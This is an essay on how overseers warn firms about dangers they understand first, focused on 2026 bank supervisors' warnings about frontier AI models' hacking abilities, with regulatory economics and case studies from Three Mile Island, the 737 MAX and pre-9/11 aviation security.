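# When overseers understand AI risk better than the firms they oversee

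## Overseers, firms and the usual direction of knowledge

Governments oversee firms whose mistakes can hurt outsiders, such as banks, airlines, nuclear plants and, more recently, companies that build or use artificial intelligence. An overseer is any public body that does this, whether or not it can compel a firm to act. Economists who write about regulation usually assume that the firm knows more than its overseer, and they have worked out in some detail how the overseer can get the firm to reveal what it knows. But an overseer sometimes learns of a danger before the firms that would have to guard against it. It then has to tell them in a way they will believe and can use. Bank supervisors in several countries were in roughly this position in 2026, when they warned banks about what the newest AI models could do to banks' computer systems.

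### The parties

When a bank buys an AI model to help it process loan applications and write software, the company that built and trained the model, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, is the developer. The bank is the deployer because it uses a model another company built. A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time.

Firms often know little about the AI they buy. APRA (2026), the Australian authority that supervises banks, insurers and pension funds, studied a group of large firms in late 2025 and found that their boards relied too much on vendors' presentations and summaries. AI often arrived inside other software, so firms could not always tell which underlying model they depended on or judge its security themselves. Few firms had a tested plan for replacing a critical AI provider.

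The bank also has a supervisor, an authority that monitors individual firms continuously and judges how they manage risk. In Britain this is the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England. An American bank answers to one or more agencies, such as the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). A security agency, such as Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, studies attackers and advises organisations on defending their computers.

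An AI safety institute is a government body that tests AI models and studies their risks, usually without power to make or enforce rules. The British one began in 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce and is now the AI Security Institute. *When machines attack* (Crisanto, Currat and Yong, 2026), published by the Bank for International Settlements, describes how the institute's staff test a model's hacking skills. They give the model isolated puzzles, then put it into a simulated company network and count how many steps of an attack it completes on its own. The institute can learn a good deal from these tests about what a model could do to a bank, but almost nothing about any particular bank.

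### What a supervisor can do, and what binds the bank

Much of a supervisor's work is gathering information. The Prudential Regulation Authority (2023) reports that banks send it regular data returns and that their directors and managers meet its staff. Supervisors also go on site to examine one area in depth, such as a trading desk, where they talk to employees, read internal documents and run tests. They have statutory powers to demand information and to commission a report from a "skilled person", typically a professional services company.

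Supervisors then meet among themselves to agree on the main risks at each bank. They then send most banks a tailored letter listing the risks they want dealt with, and they expect the bank to make a named senior manager responsible for each risk. The Bank of England has since announced that the cycle will take two years instead of one.

If persuasion fails, the Prudential Regulation Authority can impose requirements on a single bank or restrict its activities. It can also punish breaches of its rules by fining the bank, censuring it publicly or banning individuals from the industry. It concedes that its judgements will sometimes differ from the firms', and that some of its judgements will turn out to be wrong in hindsight.

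Statutes, formal rules and requirements imposed on a particular firm have legal force, but a supervisor's guidance generally does not. In Australia, APRA's prudential standards are legally binding, while its practice guides, letters and FAQs are supporting guidance. APRA's letter reporting on AI at large firms therefore creates no new legal duty. But APRA warned in the letter that it would take stronger action, including enforcement where appropriate, against firms that manage AI risks inadequately.

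It can do so because of the standards behind the letter. One of them, listed on APRA's *Standards and practice guides* page, requires most of the firms APRA supervises to keep a risk management framework that covers all material risks. The letter is not binding, but a bank that ignores it will find it harder to argue that it has met the standard.

American agencies have distinguished guidance from law more sharply. The FDIC (2021) said in a rule that supervisory guidance lacks the force of law and creates no binding obligations for the public. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau announced its own version in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Issues Final Rule*, stating that it does not take enforcement action against firms or issue supervisory criticisms for departing from guidance.

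Between guidance and enforcement, American examiners use a "matter requiring attention", a finding that something at the bank needs fixing. A think tank's commentary, the American Action Forum's *Bank Supervision*, describes these findings as "nonbinding but influential". The OCC and the FDIC tightened the conditions for issuing them with effect from 2 November 2026, as the law firm Orrick reported in *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). The OCC, in *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), set out how the new scheme works:

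- **Supervisory observation.** An examiner may point out a weakness informally. The bank decides what, if anything, to do about it.
- **Matter requiring attention.** The bank's practice must depart from generally accepted standards of prudent operation, and it must either have caused material financial harm already or be something that "could reasonably be expected to" cause it. A material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund also counts, as does an actual breach of banking law.
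- **Enforcement over an unsafe or unsound practice.** The practice must again depart from accepted standards. Harm that has not yet happened must be likely, and a mere possibility is not enough.

These thresholds matter a good deal when the danger is new, because generally accepted standards grow out of experience with older dangers. When an overseer learns that banks are repairing their software too slowly, a bank that keeps to the same timetable as its peers may not be departing from any accepted standard. On a plain reading of the rule, the examiner could then do little more than offer an observation, unless the bank had also broken a law.

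Security agencies and AI safety institutes influence banks mostly through advice, and a supervisor can give banks some added reason to heed it. In its letter on AI, for example, APRA told firms to take note of what the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber security agency, had published about frontier models.

### Why economists start from a better-informed firm

*Recent Developments in the Theory of Regulation* (Armstrong and Sappington, 2005) gives ordinary reasons for expecting a firm to know more than its regulator. The firm has greater resources, runs production every day, and deals directly with customers. Our bank knows which of its computer systems are twenty years old and what replacing them would cost, but its supervisor knows this only if the bank discloses it or an inspector finds it.

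The bank may also prefer that the supervisor not find out. The Prudential Regulation Authority notes that firms have incentives to run their business less prudently than the public interest requires, partly because a bank's failure also costs people who never shared in its profits.

*Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs* (Baron and Myerson, 1982) provides the standard model of this problem. A regulator sets a monopolist's price and can also pay it a subsidy, but does not know the monopolist's costs and has to rely on what the monopolist reports. The regulator wants the best result for customers, while giving some weight to the firm's profit. It must set terms under which the firm does not make a loss and cannot gain by lying about its costs.

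A small example, based on Armstrong and Sappington's simplified version, illustrates this. Suppose a water company is the only supplier in a town, and each unit of water costs it either £6 or £10 to supply. The company knows which, but the regulator knows only that the two are equally likely. At a price of £10, the town buys 100 units. If the regulator asks the company for its cost and sets the price to match, a company whose cost is £6 will answer "£10" and make £4 on each of 100 units, or £400, instead of the nothing it would earn by telling the truth.

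The regulator therefore has to pay a low-cost company to report its costs honestly. It offers one deal to a company that reports low costs and another to a company that reports high costs, with terms that leave a low-cost company at least as well off telling the truth as lying. If the price in the high-cost deal is £10, the regulator has to allow an honest low-cost company a profit of £400.

The regulator can reduce that sum by making the lie less attractive. Suppose the regulator raises the price in the high-cost deal to £12, so the town buys only 80 units, and takes back the extra £2 a unit, so a company with true costs of £10 still just breaks even. A low-cost company that lies now gains £4 on each of 80 units, so £320 is enough to keep it honest. But if costs really are £10, the town goes without 20 units that people would have bought at cost. If the regulator values a pound of company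 profit at half a pound to customers, £12 is the best compromise.

So the public loses something from the firm's private knowledge even under the best available policy. Economists still build on this result. In *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers*, Amador and Bagwell (2022) assume the regulator cannot use subsidies and work out when a simple price cap is its best option.

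Audits are another remedy. *Regulation, Asymmetric Information, and Auditing* (Baron and Besanko, 1984) derives a policy in which the regulator audits a firm that reports high costs and orders a refund if the true costs prove lower. Bank supervision has rough counterparts to all of this. Data returns are the firm's report, and a skilled person can serve as the auditor.

There is even a reward for candour. Guynn and Williams (2026), in *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*, told Federal Reserve examiners in April 2026 how to treat a bank that finds a serious deficiency itself and promptly starts a reasonable repair. Such a bank should normally receive an observation in place of a matter requiring attention. (The Federal Reserve (2026) issued a newer version of these principles on 24 September.)

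### When the overseer knows first

The danger that supervisors raised with banks in 2026 concerned software vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses that an attacker can use. From the moment somebody discovers a vulnerability until the bank installs a patch to correct it, the bank is open to anyone who knows about the weakness and can reach the system. The software's maker has to learn of the flaw and write the patch, and the bank then has to test and install it without breaking services that customers rely on. Crisanto and colleagues write that the time between discovery and attack has shrunk from weeks to minutes. Repair has not kept pace. They cite figures from the telecoms company Verizon showing that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the critical vulnerabilities identified by the US cyber security agency in 2025, down from 38% the year before. Unpatched flaws gave attackers their way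 in for 31% of breaches, against 13% for stolen or misused login details.

Suppose an AI safety institute discovers that a new model can find and use such weaknesses much faster than our bank's patching timetable allows for. The bank does not know this, so its supervisor could demand every document the bank holds and still not learn it. An audit would check the bank's account of its own systems, which might be accurate. Rewarding the bank for honesty would not help either, since it is hiding nothing. These remedies all pass knowledge from the firm to the overseer, but in this case the overseer has to inform the firm.

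Another difference seems to us at least as important. Armstrong and Sappington point out that the regulator in such models, though imperfectly informed, knows exactly how its knowledge is limited. The water regulator does not know the company's cost, but it knows the cost is either £6 or £10, so it knows what to ask. A bank that has never heard of the new model's abilities does not know to ask about them.

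When an overseer sees a danger before the firm does, neither side knows everything the decision requires, so the overseer should not simply decide alone. The institute understands the hazard, but the bank still knows better which of its systems the hazard would reach and which protections work there. The bank also still has a reason to mislead its supervisor, and if asked to patch faster it may exaggerate the cost, much as the water company did. Armstrong and Sappington describe a special case in which one side does know enough to decide alone. A regulator that cares equally about profit and customers can pay the firm an amount equal to the customers' whole benefit and let it choose the price. The firm then picks the price that is best for everyone, because it has all the information it needs.

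Supervisors already pass some knowledge down to firms. Guynn and Williams instructed Federal Reserve staff to share the results of multi-bank reviews confidentially with the banks involved, including comparisons between them. APRA published what it had learned from large firms partly so that others could use it. In both cases, though, the supervisor was mainly passing on what it had gathered from firms.

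Overseers sometimes have good reasons to withhold what they know. The Prudential Regulation Authority places every bank on a five-stage scale of closeness to failure but does not routinely tell even the bank its stage, partly because disclosure could destabilise a bank under stress. Similarly, if a security agency warns every bank about a vulnerability that has no patch, the warning may also reach people who would exploit it.

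## What it means for an overseer to know more

Protecting a bank against a new danger takes three kinds of knowledge. Hazard knowledge covers what the danger is, who or what could cause it, and how likely it is. Exposure knowledge covers which of the bank's systems and customers the danger would affect. Control knowledge covers which protections work in that bank and what they cost. An overseer can know much more than the bank about the hazard but much less about its exposure and controls.

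### Hazard, exposure and control

The British AI Security Institute's tests produce hazard knowledge. *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026) reports the institute's results for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and released only to selected partners. Mythos solved 68.6% of the institute's expert-level hacking puzzles, more than any earlier model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% a few weeks later. Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that the computing for a full attack with Mythos would cost $5,000 to $10,000.

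Few banks could have produced these figures themselves, but the figures measure only what a model can do. How often somebody will use it against a bank also depends on who can get the model and what they want. In July, the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that watches for threats to the financial system as a whole, published its own assessment, *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026). The ESRB concedes that data on how these models perform in real-world use are limited, though it finds the available evidence consistent. The overseer's evidence is weakest on how likely an attack is, which is what a bank most needs to know when setting a security budget.

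For the most part, the bank understands its own exposure better than its overseer does, although APRA found gaps in firms' knowledge of their own AI. The bank's engineers know which system runs the payments and what else would stop if that system failed.

The bank's advantage is probably largest on controls. Patches take time to test, and the ESRB notes that old systems are hard to secure because their designers often gave little thought to security. Patching too quickly is also risky. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world, and the ESRB cites estimates that it cost Fortune 500 companies alone more than $5 billion. An overseer that tells every bank to patch within a day needs to know which systems would keep working if patched that quickly, and it usually has to ask the banks.

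### An example with numbers

Suppose a successful attack would cost a bank £200 million. For £5 million a year, the bank could divide its network into sealed segments, so that an intruder in one cannot reach the rest. The bank puts the chance of a successful attack at 2% a year. The overseer, which has seen test results that the bank has not, puts it at 10%. Both at first assume that the segments would halve the chance.

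The yearly benefit of the control is the loss from an attack, times the chance of an attack, times the share of that chance the control removes. On the bank's figure this is £200 million × 2% × ½, or £2 million, which is less than the control's £5 million cost, so the bank declines. On the overseer's figure the benefit is £10 million, so a bank that knew what the overseer knows would buy the control.

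Now suppose the bank's engineers know that several old systems on their network have to connect to every other system. The segments would not be fully isolated, so the control would cut the chance of a successful attack by only a fifth.

| Whose knowledge goes in | Yearly chance of attack | Cut from the control | Yearly benefit | Worth £5 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's estimate of the hazard, general assumption about the control | 2% | half | £2 million | No |
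| Overseer's estimate of the hazard, general assumption about the control | 10% | half | £10 million | Yes |
| Overseer's estimate of the hazard, bank's knowledge of the control | 10% | a fifth | £4 million | No |

Based on what both parties know, the bank should not buy the control, and an overseer that simply ordered it would waste £1 million a year. Left alone, the bank would have made the right choice about this control for the wrong reason, but its mistake about the hazard would still hurt it in other decisions. The bank thinks its expected loss is £4 million a year, when the true figure is £20 million. If another control cost £8 million and really did halve the chance, the bank should buy it, but it never would based on its own estimate of 2%.

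The overseer can give useful advice without knowing the bank's network. At a 10% chance of attack, a £5 million control is worth buying if it removes more than a quarter of the risk. The bank can judge whether the control would remove that much on its own systems. Like the water company, it may understate the reduction to save money, so the overseer has some reason to have an independent expert check an estimate of "a fifth" before accepting it.

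### Caution, authority and hindsight

A supervisor might agree with the bank that the chance of a large loss is 2% and still want the control because it is more cautious, meaning less willing to take that risk. One way to tell caution from knowledge is to imagine the two sides sharing all their evidence. The bank's estimate should move towards the overseer's if the overseer knew more. If the overseer was only more cautious, the two will still disagree about what to do, even though their estimates match. The test is imperfect, since sensible people can read the same evidence differently.

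Surveys of how worried people are cannot show whether overseers know more about a risk or just worry more about it. For *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed 628 organisations, including 130 central banks and other financial regulators. Among the regulators, 59% counted cyber and operational resilience among the main risks of AI, against 46% of financial firms and 32% of companies selling AI. The Centre suggests that such differences may reflect each group's role and incentives. More firms than regulators worried about losing human oversight of automated work (55% against 42%). If greater worry meant greater knowledge, regulators would know more about cyber risks, but firms would know more about the loss of human oversight.

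An overseer's authority does not depend on how much it knows. A supervisor can order a bank to act on the supervisor's own mistaken belief, and the AI Security Institute cannot order a bank to do anything, however good its tests are.

Hindsight is harder to guard against. After a breach, people remember the warning that came true and forget the others from the same office. Showing that an overseer knew requires a dated record from before the event, a warning specific enough that it could have turned out wrong, and a count of the similar warnings that did not come true.

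An overseer can be said to know more about a danger than a firm does if, before the harm occurs, the overseer has good evidence that the firm doesn't have, and the firm would change its estimate of the danger if it saw and understood that evidence.

### Firms that have not heard, do not believe or do not act

A bank may leave a weakness unfixed after an overseer's warning for several reasons. The overseer may conclude that the bank does not understand the danger, but the warning may never have reached anyone who could act on it. The bank may also have read the warning and thought it wrong, or accepted it and either decided to do nothing or not yet acted.

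*Didn't You Hear Me?*, by Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues, describes a 2017 experiment that found three problems with warning website owners about security flaws. The researchers identified more than 24,000 web domains with one of two flaws and randomly assigned each domain either to one of six versions of an email warning or to a control group that received none. They then checked daily whether the owners had fixed the flaw. One version contained a logo that loaded from the researchers' server, which showed them when somebody opened the message. Spam filters stopped some warnings, some recipients did not trust the sender, and others knew about the flaw but still hesitated to fix it.

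British businesses show a similar spread. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), commissioned by Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) with the Home Office, found that only 17% of businesses recognised Cyber Essentials, the government-backed certificate for basic security, when interviewers named it. Just 1% mentioned the National Cyber Security Centre by name as a source of advice. While 72% said their senior managers treated cyber security as a high priority, only 30% had carried out a risk assessment that covered it. Among businesses that were using, adopting or considering AI, 24% had practices for managing the cyber risks it brings.

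These figures describe small firms better than banks, since 35% of large businesses hold the certificate, against 5% of all businesses. The figures also come from the second half of 2025, before Mythos. They give overseers a reason not to overrate their own importance, because 24% of businesses told DSIT that they had controls in all five areas the certificate covers, and fewer than that had heard of the certificate.

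The remedy depends on why the bank has not acted. If it has not heard the warning, the overseer needs to get it to the right people. If it does not believe the warning, it needs evidence it can check. If it believes the warning and still does nothing, repeating it will probably not help, so the overseer has to find out why. The bank may lack staff, or expect others to bear most of the loss. Or it may be like the bank in the last row of the table, which accepts the overseer's 10% figure and is right not to buy.

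### Where a lead could come from

Secret intelligence is the most obvious source of an overseer's extra knowledge. A security agency may learn that a criminal group is preparing to attack payment systems, which no bank could find out by studying its own computers. But the agency often cannot show its evidence, so the bank has to accept the conclusion without checking it. Secrecy also keeps outsiders from catching the agency's mistakes. Aldasoro and colleagues add that geopolitics can limit the sharing of threat intelligence between countries.

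An overseer can also see across many firms. Ten banks may depend on the same small software supplier without knowing about the others, and a supervisor with all ten supplier lists would notice. Partly for this purpose, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. The ESRB points out that the law exempts some firms and that the registers may miss suppliers further down the chain, including the volunteers who maintain free software. *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, an International Monetary Fund note by Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026), says that both firms and authorities may have an incomplete picture of where the important concentrations are.

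Financial regulators could have the advantage of seeing AI use across many firms, but most have not yet collected the data. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that 24% of authorities gather data on firms' adoption of AI, 18% on dependence on outside AI suppliers and 13% on AI-related cyber risks. It also found that 43% had no plans to collect adoption data within two years.

Some AI safety institutes can test models before release, which gives them a lead over almost everyone except the developer. This lead can be short, as GPT-5.5 matched Mythos within weeks. It also depends on the developer's consent and on the developer's government, and most overseers do not have it. According to the ESRB, Anthropic and OpenAI at first gave access mainly to institutions in the United States, including some financial firms, and to none in the EU. Some EU institutions later gained access,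 but Anthropic then revoked access to its latest models, citing American export controls. For part of 2026, an American bank with access probably knew more about these models than the EU's own financial authorities did. The bank could also run a model on its own code to learn about the hazard and its own exposure at the same time.

Freedom from sales pressure is a weaker source of better understanding. A company selling an AI product has a reason to play down its dangers that an overseer lacks. But this only helps the overseer judge evidence fairly once it has some. Overseers also have pressures of their own, since an official usually gets more blame for failing to warn of a disaster than for warning of one that never comes. And sales incentives can lead a company to play up dangers, because a developer that describes its model as dangerously good at hacking is also advertising how capable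 it is.

An overseer's concern for losses that fall on others is a difference of interest, not of knowledge, though it often appears on lists like this. Suppose the bank and the overseer agree that the chance of an attack is 2% a year, that a control would halve it, and that an attack would cost the bank £200 million and its customers and other banks a further £400 million. The control is then worth £2 million a year to the bank and £6 million to everyone together. The overseer wants the bank to spend the £5 million the control costs, and the bank does not want to, even though both have the same information.

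Adrian and colleagues justify public intervention in roughly these terms, because firms' private incentives may lead to less security than is best for society. Aldasoro and colleagues apply the same reasoning to finding and disclosing software flaws, where much of the benefit goes to other users of the same code. Both arguments seem sound, and neither requires an overseer to be better informed. A warning would not settle the disagreement in the example, because the bank would learn nothing from it. The overseer would have to change what the bank pays, through a binding requirement, a fine or liability for the wider damage.

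### Relayed warnings and lucky ones

Some overseers only pass on what a developer has told them. The ESRB's July assessment comes fairly close to this. It repeatedly describes what the models are "reported" to do, and it takes its test figures from the AI Security Institute. Under the definition above, the ESRB knew more than a European bank that had not seen those results, but no more than one that had read them when the institute published them.

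Relaying has other limits. If the bank asks whether the attack would work against its own kind of defences, the institute could run another test, but an overseer that relays the developer's findings would have to ask the developer. That overseer would also repeat the developer's errors. Adrian and colleagues warn that authorities may underestimate what a model can do if they rely too heavily on benchmark scores or developers' own certifications. Mythos scored 100% on Cybench, a standard test of hacking skill, which shows only that its ability is at least as great as the test can measure.

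Repetition can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. In June and July 2026 a bank could have read warnings from the IMF, the Bank for International Settlements and the ESRB, all of which mention Mythos completing the same 32-step simulated attack at the AI Security Institute. On that point, the three warnings gave the bank only one piece of evidence. An overseer that relays a claim still adds something when it checks the claim, works out what it means for banks, or gets it read by a board that would not read a developer's technical report.

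The other hard case is an overseer that is right by luck. Suppose an official who has seen no tests puts the chance of a successful attack in the next year at 10% out of habit, and an attack succeeds that year. The official did not know more than the bank, because the official had no evidence to share. The attack is still some evidence for the higher figure. If 2% and 10% had seemed equally plausible beforehand, the attack makes 10% five times as likely as 2% to be the true figure. A year without a successful attack barely changes the odds, since that would happen 98% of the time if the true figure were 2% and 90% of the time if it were 10%. So an overseer with excellent evidence will usually look wrong in any single year at any single bank.

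Results from many banks can help show which figure is right. Among a hundred similar banks, one figure implies two successful attacks a year and the other implies ten, so a few years' results would normally distinguish them if the attacks were independent. But if all hundred banks run the same software, one flaw could bring down ten of them in a week, and those ten breaches would provide little more evidence than one. Banks that heed the warning also distort the count by preventing attacks. When a danger is new, a bank has little besides the overseer's reasons to judge the warning by, so it should ask for them.

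### What surveys show about overseers' AI skills

Financial regulators lag behind firms in using AI, and many say they lack the skills to supervise it. A survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that 40% of firms had reached an advanced stage of adoption, compared with 20% of regulators, and that 48% of regulators were still exploring AI or barely using it. Among regulators, 41% in advanced economies and 62% in emerging and developing ones said that insufficient technical expertise in AI hinders their monitoring of its use in finance. Reuters, in *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns* (2026), reported that the survey had raised doubts about regulators' ability to monitor and combat the risks of models like Mythos.

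Fernández, Charnay and colleagues, writing for the financial information company S&P Global, cite a December 2025 study of 148 supervisors. Of these supervisors, 56% reported limited capacity to supervise technology-driven innovation, and 54% said they were not well enough equipped to assess AI tools and models. Only 2% had deployed generative AI widely, compared with 30% of financial firms.

The adoption figures are weaker evidence of who understands the hazards than Reuters implies. A bank that uses AI to summarise documents does not learn from this what a frontier model could do to its network. Many firms also lack expertise. When the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance asked about obstacles to their own use of AI, 47% of regulators and 41% of firms said they lacked skilled people. The answers about supervisory skills are more worrying, because a supervisor that cannot assess AI tools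 will struggle to judge a bank's reply about which protections would work, even if it can pass on an institute's estimate of the hazard.

Supervisors do seem to be catching up in their use of AI. *Supervisors report sharp increase in AI adoption* (2026), from the trade publication Central Banking, puts the share using it at about three-quarters, up from 24% a year earlier, though the sample was only 35 institutions and any use at all counted. The most common uses were summarising and preparing documents, according to Central Banking's *Supervision Benchmarks 2026* (2026). *Credit risk is supervisors' top priority* (2026) reports that supervisors in the same exercise scored credit risk highest among their priorities for the next 12 months, and AI and climate risks lowest.

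Regulators also expect less of AI than the firms they oversee do. The *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Garvey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which summarises the Cambridge survey, reports that 28% of regulators expected artificial general intelligence by 2030, against 50% of financial firms. Either group may be wrong, but these surveys offer little evidence that financial regulators generally know more about AI than firms do. The case is stronger for a few specialised bodies, such as the AI Security Institute, which test AI models directly and do not supervise banks.

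## Earlier cases from nuclear power, aviation, computing and cryptography

A warning protects people only if somebody notices the danger, tells the firms that can act on it and is believed, and the firms then act. In the five cases below, this process failed at different steps and succeeded once. The overseer was rarely the only one that knew of the danger. A manufacturer often knew as much or more, and the firms using its product were left uninformed.

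### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, lost cooling water and suffered severe damage. Metropolitan Edison, the local electricity company, ran the plant. Babcock & Wilcox had supplied the reactor, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) oversaw the industry.

The accident at Three Mile Island began with a small fault. A relief valve opened correctly when pressure in the cooling system rose, but then failed to close. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators believed it had closed. Water escaped for more than two hours. Pressure fell, but the gauge the operators were watching showed the water level rising, so they concluded that the system was overfilling. They cut the emergency cooling water, which had come on automatically, from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100.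 The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, in *The Need for Change* (1979), concluded that the core would have escaped damage if they had left it running.

Operators at another plant had already made the same mistake of interfering with the emergency cooling. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, in Ohio, which also had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. The operators there were luckier, because the reactor was running at only 9% of full power and they closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes. Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC both investigated, but neither told other electricity companies what the operators should have done.

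Several people saw what the incident meant. Thirteen months before the accident, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox wrote in an internal memo that the same event at full power would quite possibly have uncovered the core, and urged the company to send operators clear instructions. An NRC official pointed out the likely operator error in January 1978. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned power company, analysed the misleading combination of falling pressure and rising water level, and his work reached Babcock & Wilcox, the NRC and the NRC's safety advisers. None of this produced a notice to the plants. The President's Commission also counted nine earlier times that relief valves had stuck open at Babcock & Wilcox plants, and the company had not told its customers about them.

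The commission blamed a lack of "closure", meaning that staff raised safety issues and studied them for a while, but nobody carried them through to a decision. Regulators and engineers had also concentrated on the sudden break of a huge pipe, assuming that a plant able to survive that could survive a small leak. A 1974 government study had calculated that small leaks were much more likely and could end just as badly. By its figures, the industry should have expected an accident like this one by 1979, when American plants had accumulated more than 400 reactor-years of operation. The NRC had made no systematic use of the study.

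It is hard to say whether the NRC knew more than Metropolitan Edison. Some of its employees did, because they had evidence that would have changed how the operators read their gauges. But the commission found the same lack of understanding inside the NRC as in the control room. One official's finding is of little use to a plant until someone with the authority to write to plants accepts it.

The accident released so little radiation that the commission expected a negligible effect on physical health, but it estimated the cost at $1 billion or more. According to Devanney's *TMI Lessons*, a critical history on a personal blog, Metropolitan Edison tried to recover some of its loss by claiming $4 billion from the NRC for failing to pass on what had happened at Davis-Besse, but the NRC rejected the claim.

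The industry's own remedy was a network that collected event reports, screened them and sent out the lessons. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry had set up, ran the network. The NRC endorsed it in 1982, noting that American plants alone produced several thousand reports a year, which would be a heavy burden for any single company to screen. INPO (1982) told the NRC that the resulting experience would be "fully accessible to all utilities". INPO also gave its reports to the NRC, but in confidence. NRC researchers meanwhile searched plants' reports for "precursors", events such as the one at Davis-Besse that could have led to severe core damage if more had gone wrong. Under the new arrangements, discovering the Davis-Besse event would have depended less on one persistent engineer, although a company would still have had to read the lesson and retrain its plant's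 staff.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the 737 MAX, a new version of an old airliner, in March 2017. Boeing was the developer, and the airlines that flew the plane were the deployers. In October 2018 a Lion Air flight crashed 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. Less than five months later an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed, killing 157 (JURIST, *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe*, 2020). Both planes carried software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down to prevent a stall. In both crashes a faulty sensor triggered MCAS when the plane was not about to stall.

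Up to the first 737 MAX crash, Boeing knew the most about the plane, much as economists would expect. AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters* describes internal messages in which Boeing dismissed employees' worries about relying on a single sensor. The company did not tell the FAA about critical changes to MCAS, and it was slow to hand over a formal safety assessment.

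After the crash, the FAA learned of a risk that the airlines did not know about. In November 2018 it issued an emergency directive, binding on airlines, that told pilots how to respond if the plane kept pushing its own nose down. The directive did not mention MCAS. Boeing named the software in a message to airlines a few days later, and many pilots were angry to discover that their planes had it. In early December, FAA specialists estimated that there could be as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody corrected the design, according to the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's final report on the aircraft. The FAA let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The public first saw the estimate at a committee hearing in December 2019, nine months after the second crash.

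The estimate of 15 crashes covers decades. If the fleet flew for 40 years, that would mean one crash about every 32 months on average, and fewer in the early years, when airlines had received only a small part of the fleet. An official could accept the estimate and still think there was time to wait for a software fix instead of grounding the plane, especially with a directive in force. But the FAA's own records showed that the first crash had come about a year and a half after certification, with few of the planes in service. One crash is weak evidence, but it suggested that the true rate was higher than the estimate implied.

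Good Morning America quotes the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's preliminary findings of March 2020 as saying that Boeing and the FAA "gambled with the public's safety" after the first crash. The committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) notes that the majority party's staff wrote the final report, so it is one side's account, and the staff knew about the second crash when they judged the decision. The FAA's failure to give airlines its numerical estimate of the remaining danger is harder to defend than its decision to wait. An airline deciding whether to add simulator training, or to park its planes until the fix arrived, needed some idea of that danger. The FAA promptly used its legal power to issue an order, but the order gave airlines only a procedure and left out the estimate, which was what they most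 needed to know.

### Hijacking warnings before 11 September 2001

The FAA had nearly the opposite problem in overseeing airline security. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, it told airlines a fair amount about hijacking but required very little of them.

The FAA could warn airlines of a threat through an information circular, which left the response to them, or a security directive, which required specific measures. It sent several circulars during the summer of 2001. In one, dated 31 July, it said that some active terrorist groups were known to plan and train for hijackings, but that it had no credible evidence of specific plans to attack American civil aviation. In a presentation to airlines and airports that year, the FAA also considered a hijacker who wanted to die in a spectacular explosion, but added that no group seemed to be thinking along those lines. The 9/11 Commission's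 *Staff Report* (2004) concluded that intelligence about a growing threat had not led to any significant increase in security procedures.

The airlines' inaction is easy to understand. Extra searches cost money and delay passengers, and an airline that acted alone would have borne a cost that its competitors avoided. The circular also reported no specific plot, which gave the airlines a reason to wait.

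The FAA's own inaction is harder to explain. The agency was not part of the official intelligence community, but it had an intelligence division for civil aviation, according to the 9/11 Commission's *Staff Statement 3*. Between 1 April and 10 September 2001, its security staff prepared 105 intelligence summaries for its leaders, according to figures from the staff report cited in The Village Voice's *Fear of Flying*. Fifty-two named Osama bin Laden, and five of those discussed terrorists' training or capability for hijacking. Most of the 105 summaries placed the danger overseas. The newspaper regards this as proof that the leadership disregarded security. The figures also suggest that an official could easily have overlooked the threat, given the overseas focus and only five relevant summaries out of 105.

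Jane Garvey, who then headed the agency, told the commission that imagining attacks was easy, but deciding where to spend limited resources under uncertainty was hard. She recalled that on 10 September the country was preoccupied with flight delays, and Congress was considering a bill of rights for passengers. She said security matched the agencies' assessment of the threat. That may well be true, but it would mean that the assessment was wrong.

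Cathal Flynn, who ran the FAA's security arm for much of the 1990s, pointed out that the agency's binding directives were temporary measures that rested on the Administrator's emergency powers. By 1995 the FAA had decided that it had to raise the permanent baseline of security, and that a string of temporary orders could not do this. Permanent changes would be expensive, so the agency sought a national consensus first, and in 2001 the baseline was still too low.

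A directive in August 2001 might not have prevented the attacks. Airlines trained their crews to cooperate with hijackers because they assumed hijackers wanted to land and negotiate, and an order to search more bags would not have changed that assumption. The 9/11 Commission also found that the existing directives named only 12 people whom airlines must not carry, although other government lists held many thousands of known or suspected terrorists.

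The 9/11 Commission's staff describe how al-Qaeda's agents observed airport security in person, took surveillance flights and revised their plan accordingly. Unlike a stuck valve, an attacker may adapt to a safety notice. That gives a security agency some reason to keep its warnings vague or secret, but airlines find vague warnings easiest to ignore. Secrecy also slowed the release of the staff's full study. The National Archives received a less redacted version only in September 2005, after the executive branch had reviewed it a second time.

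### The year 2000 date problem

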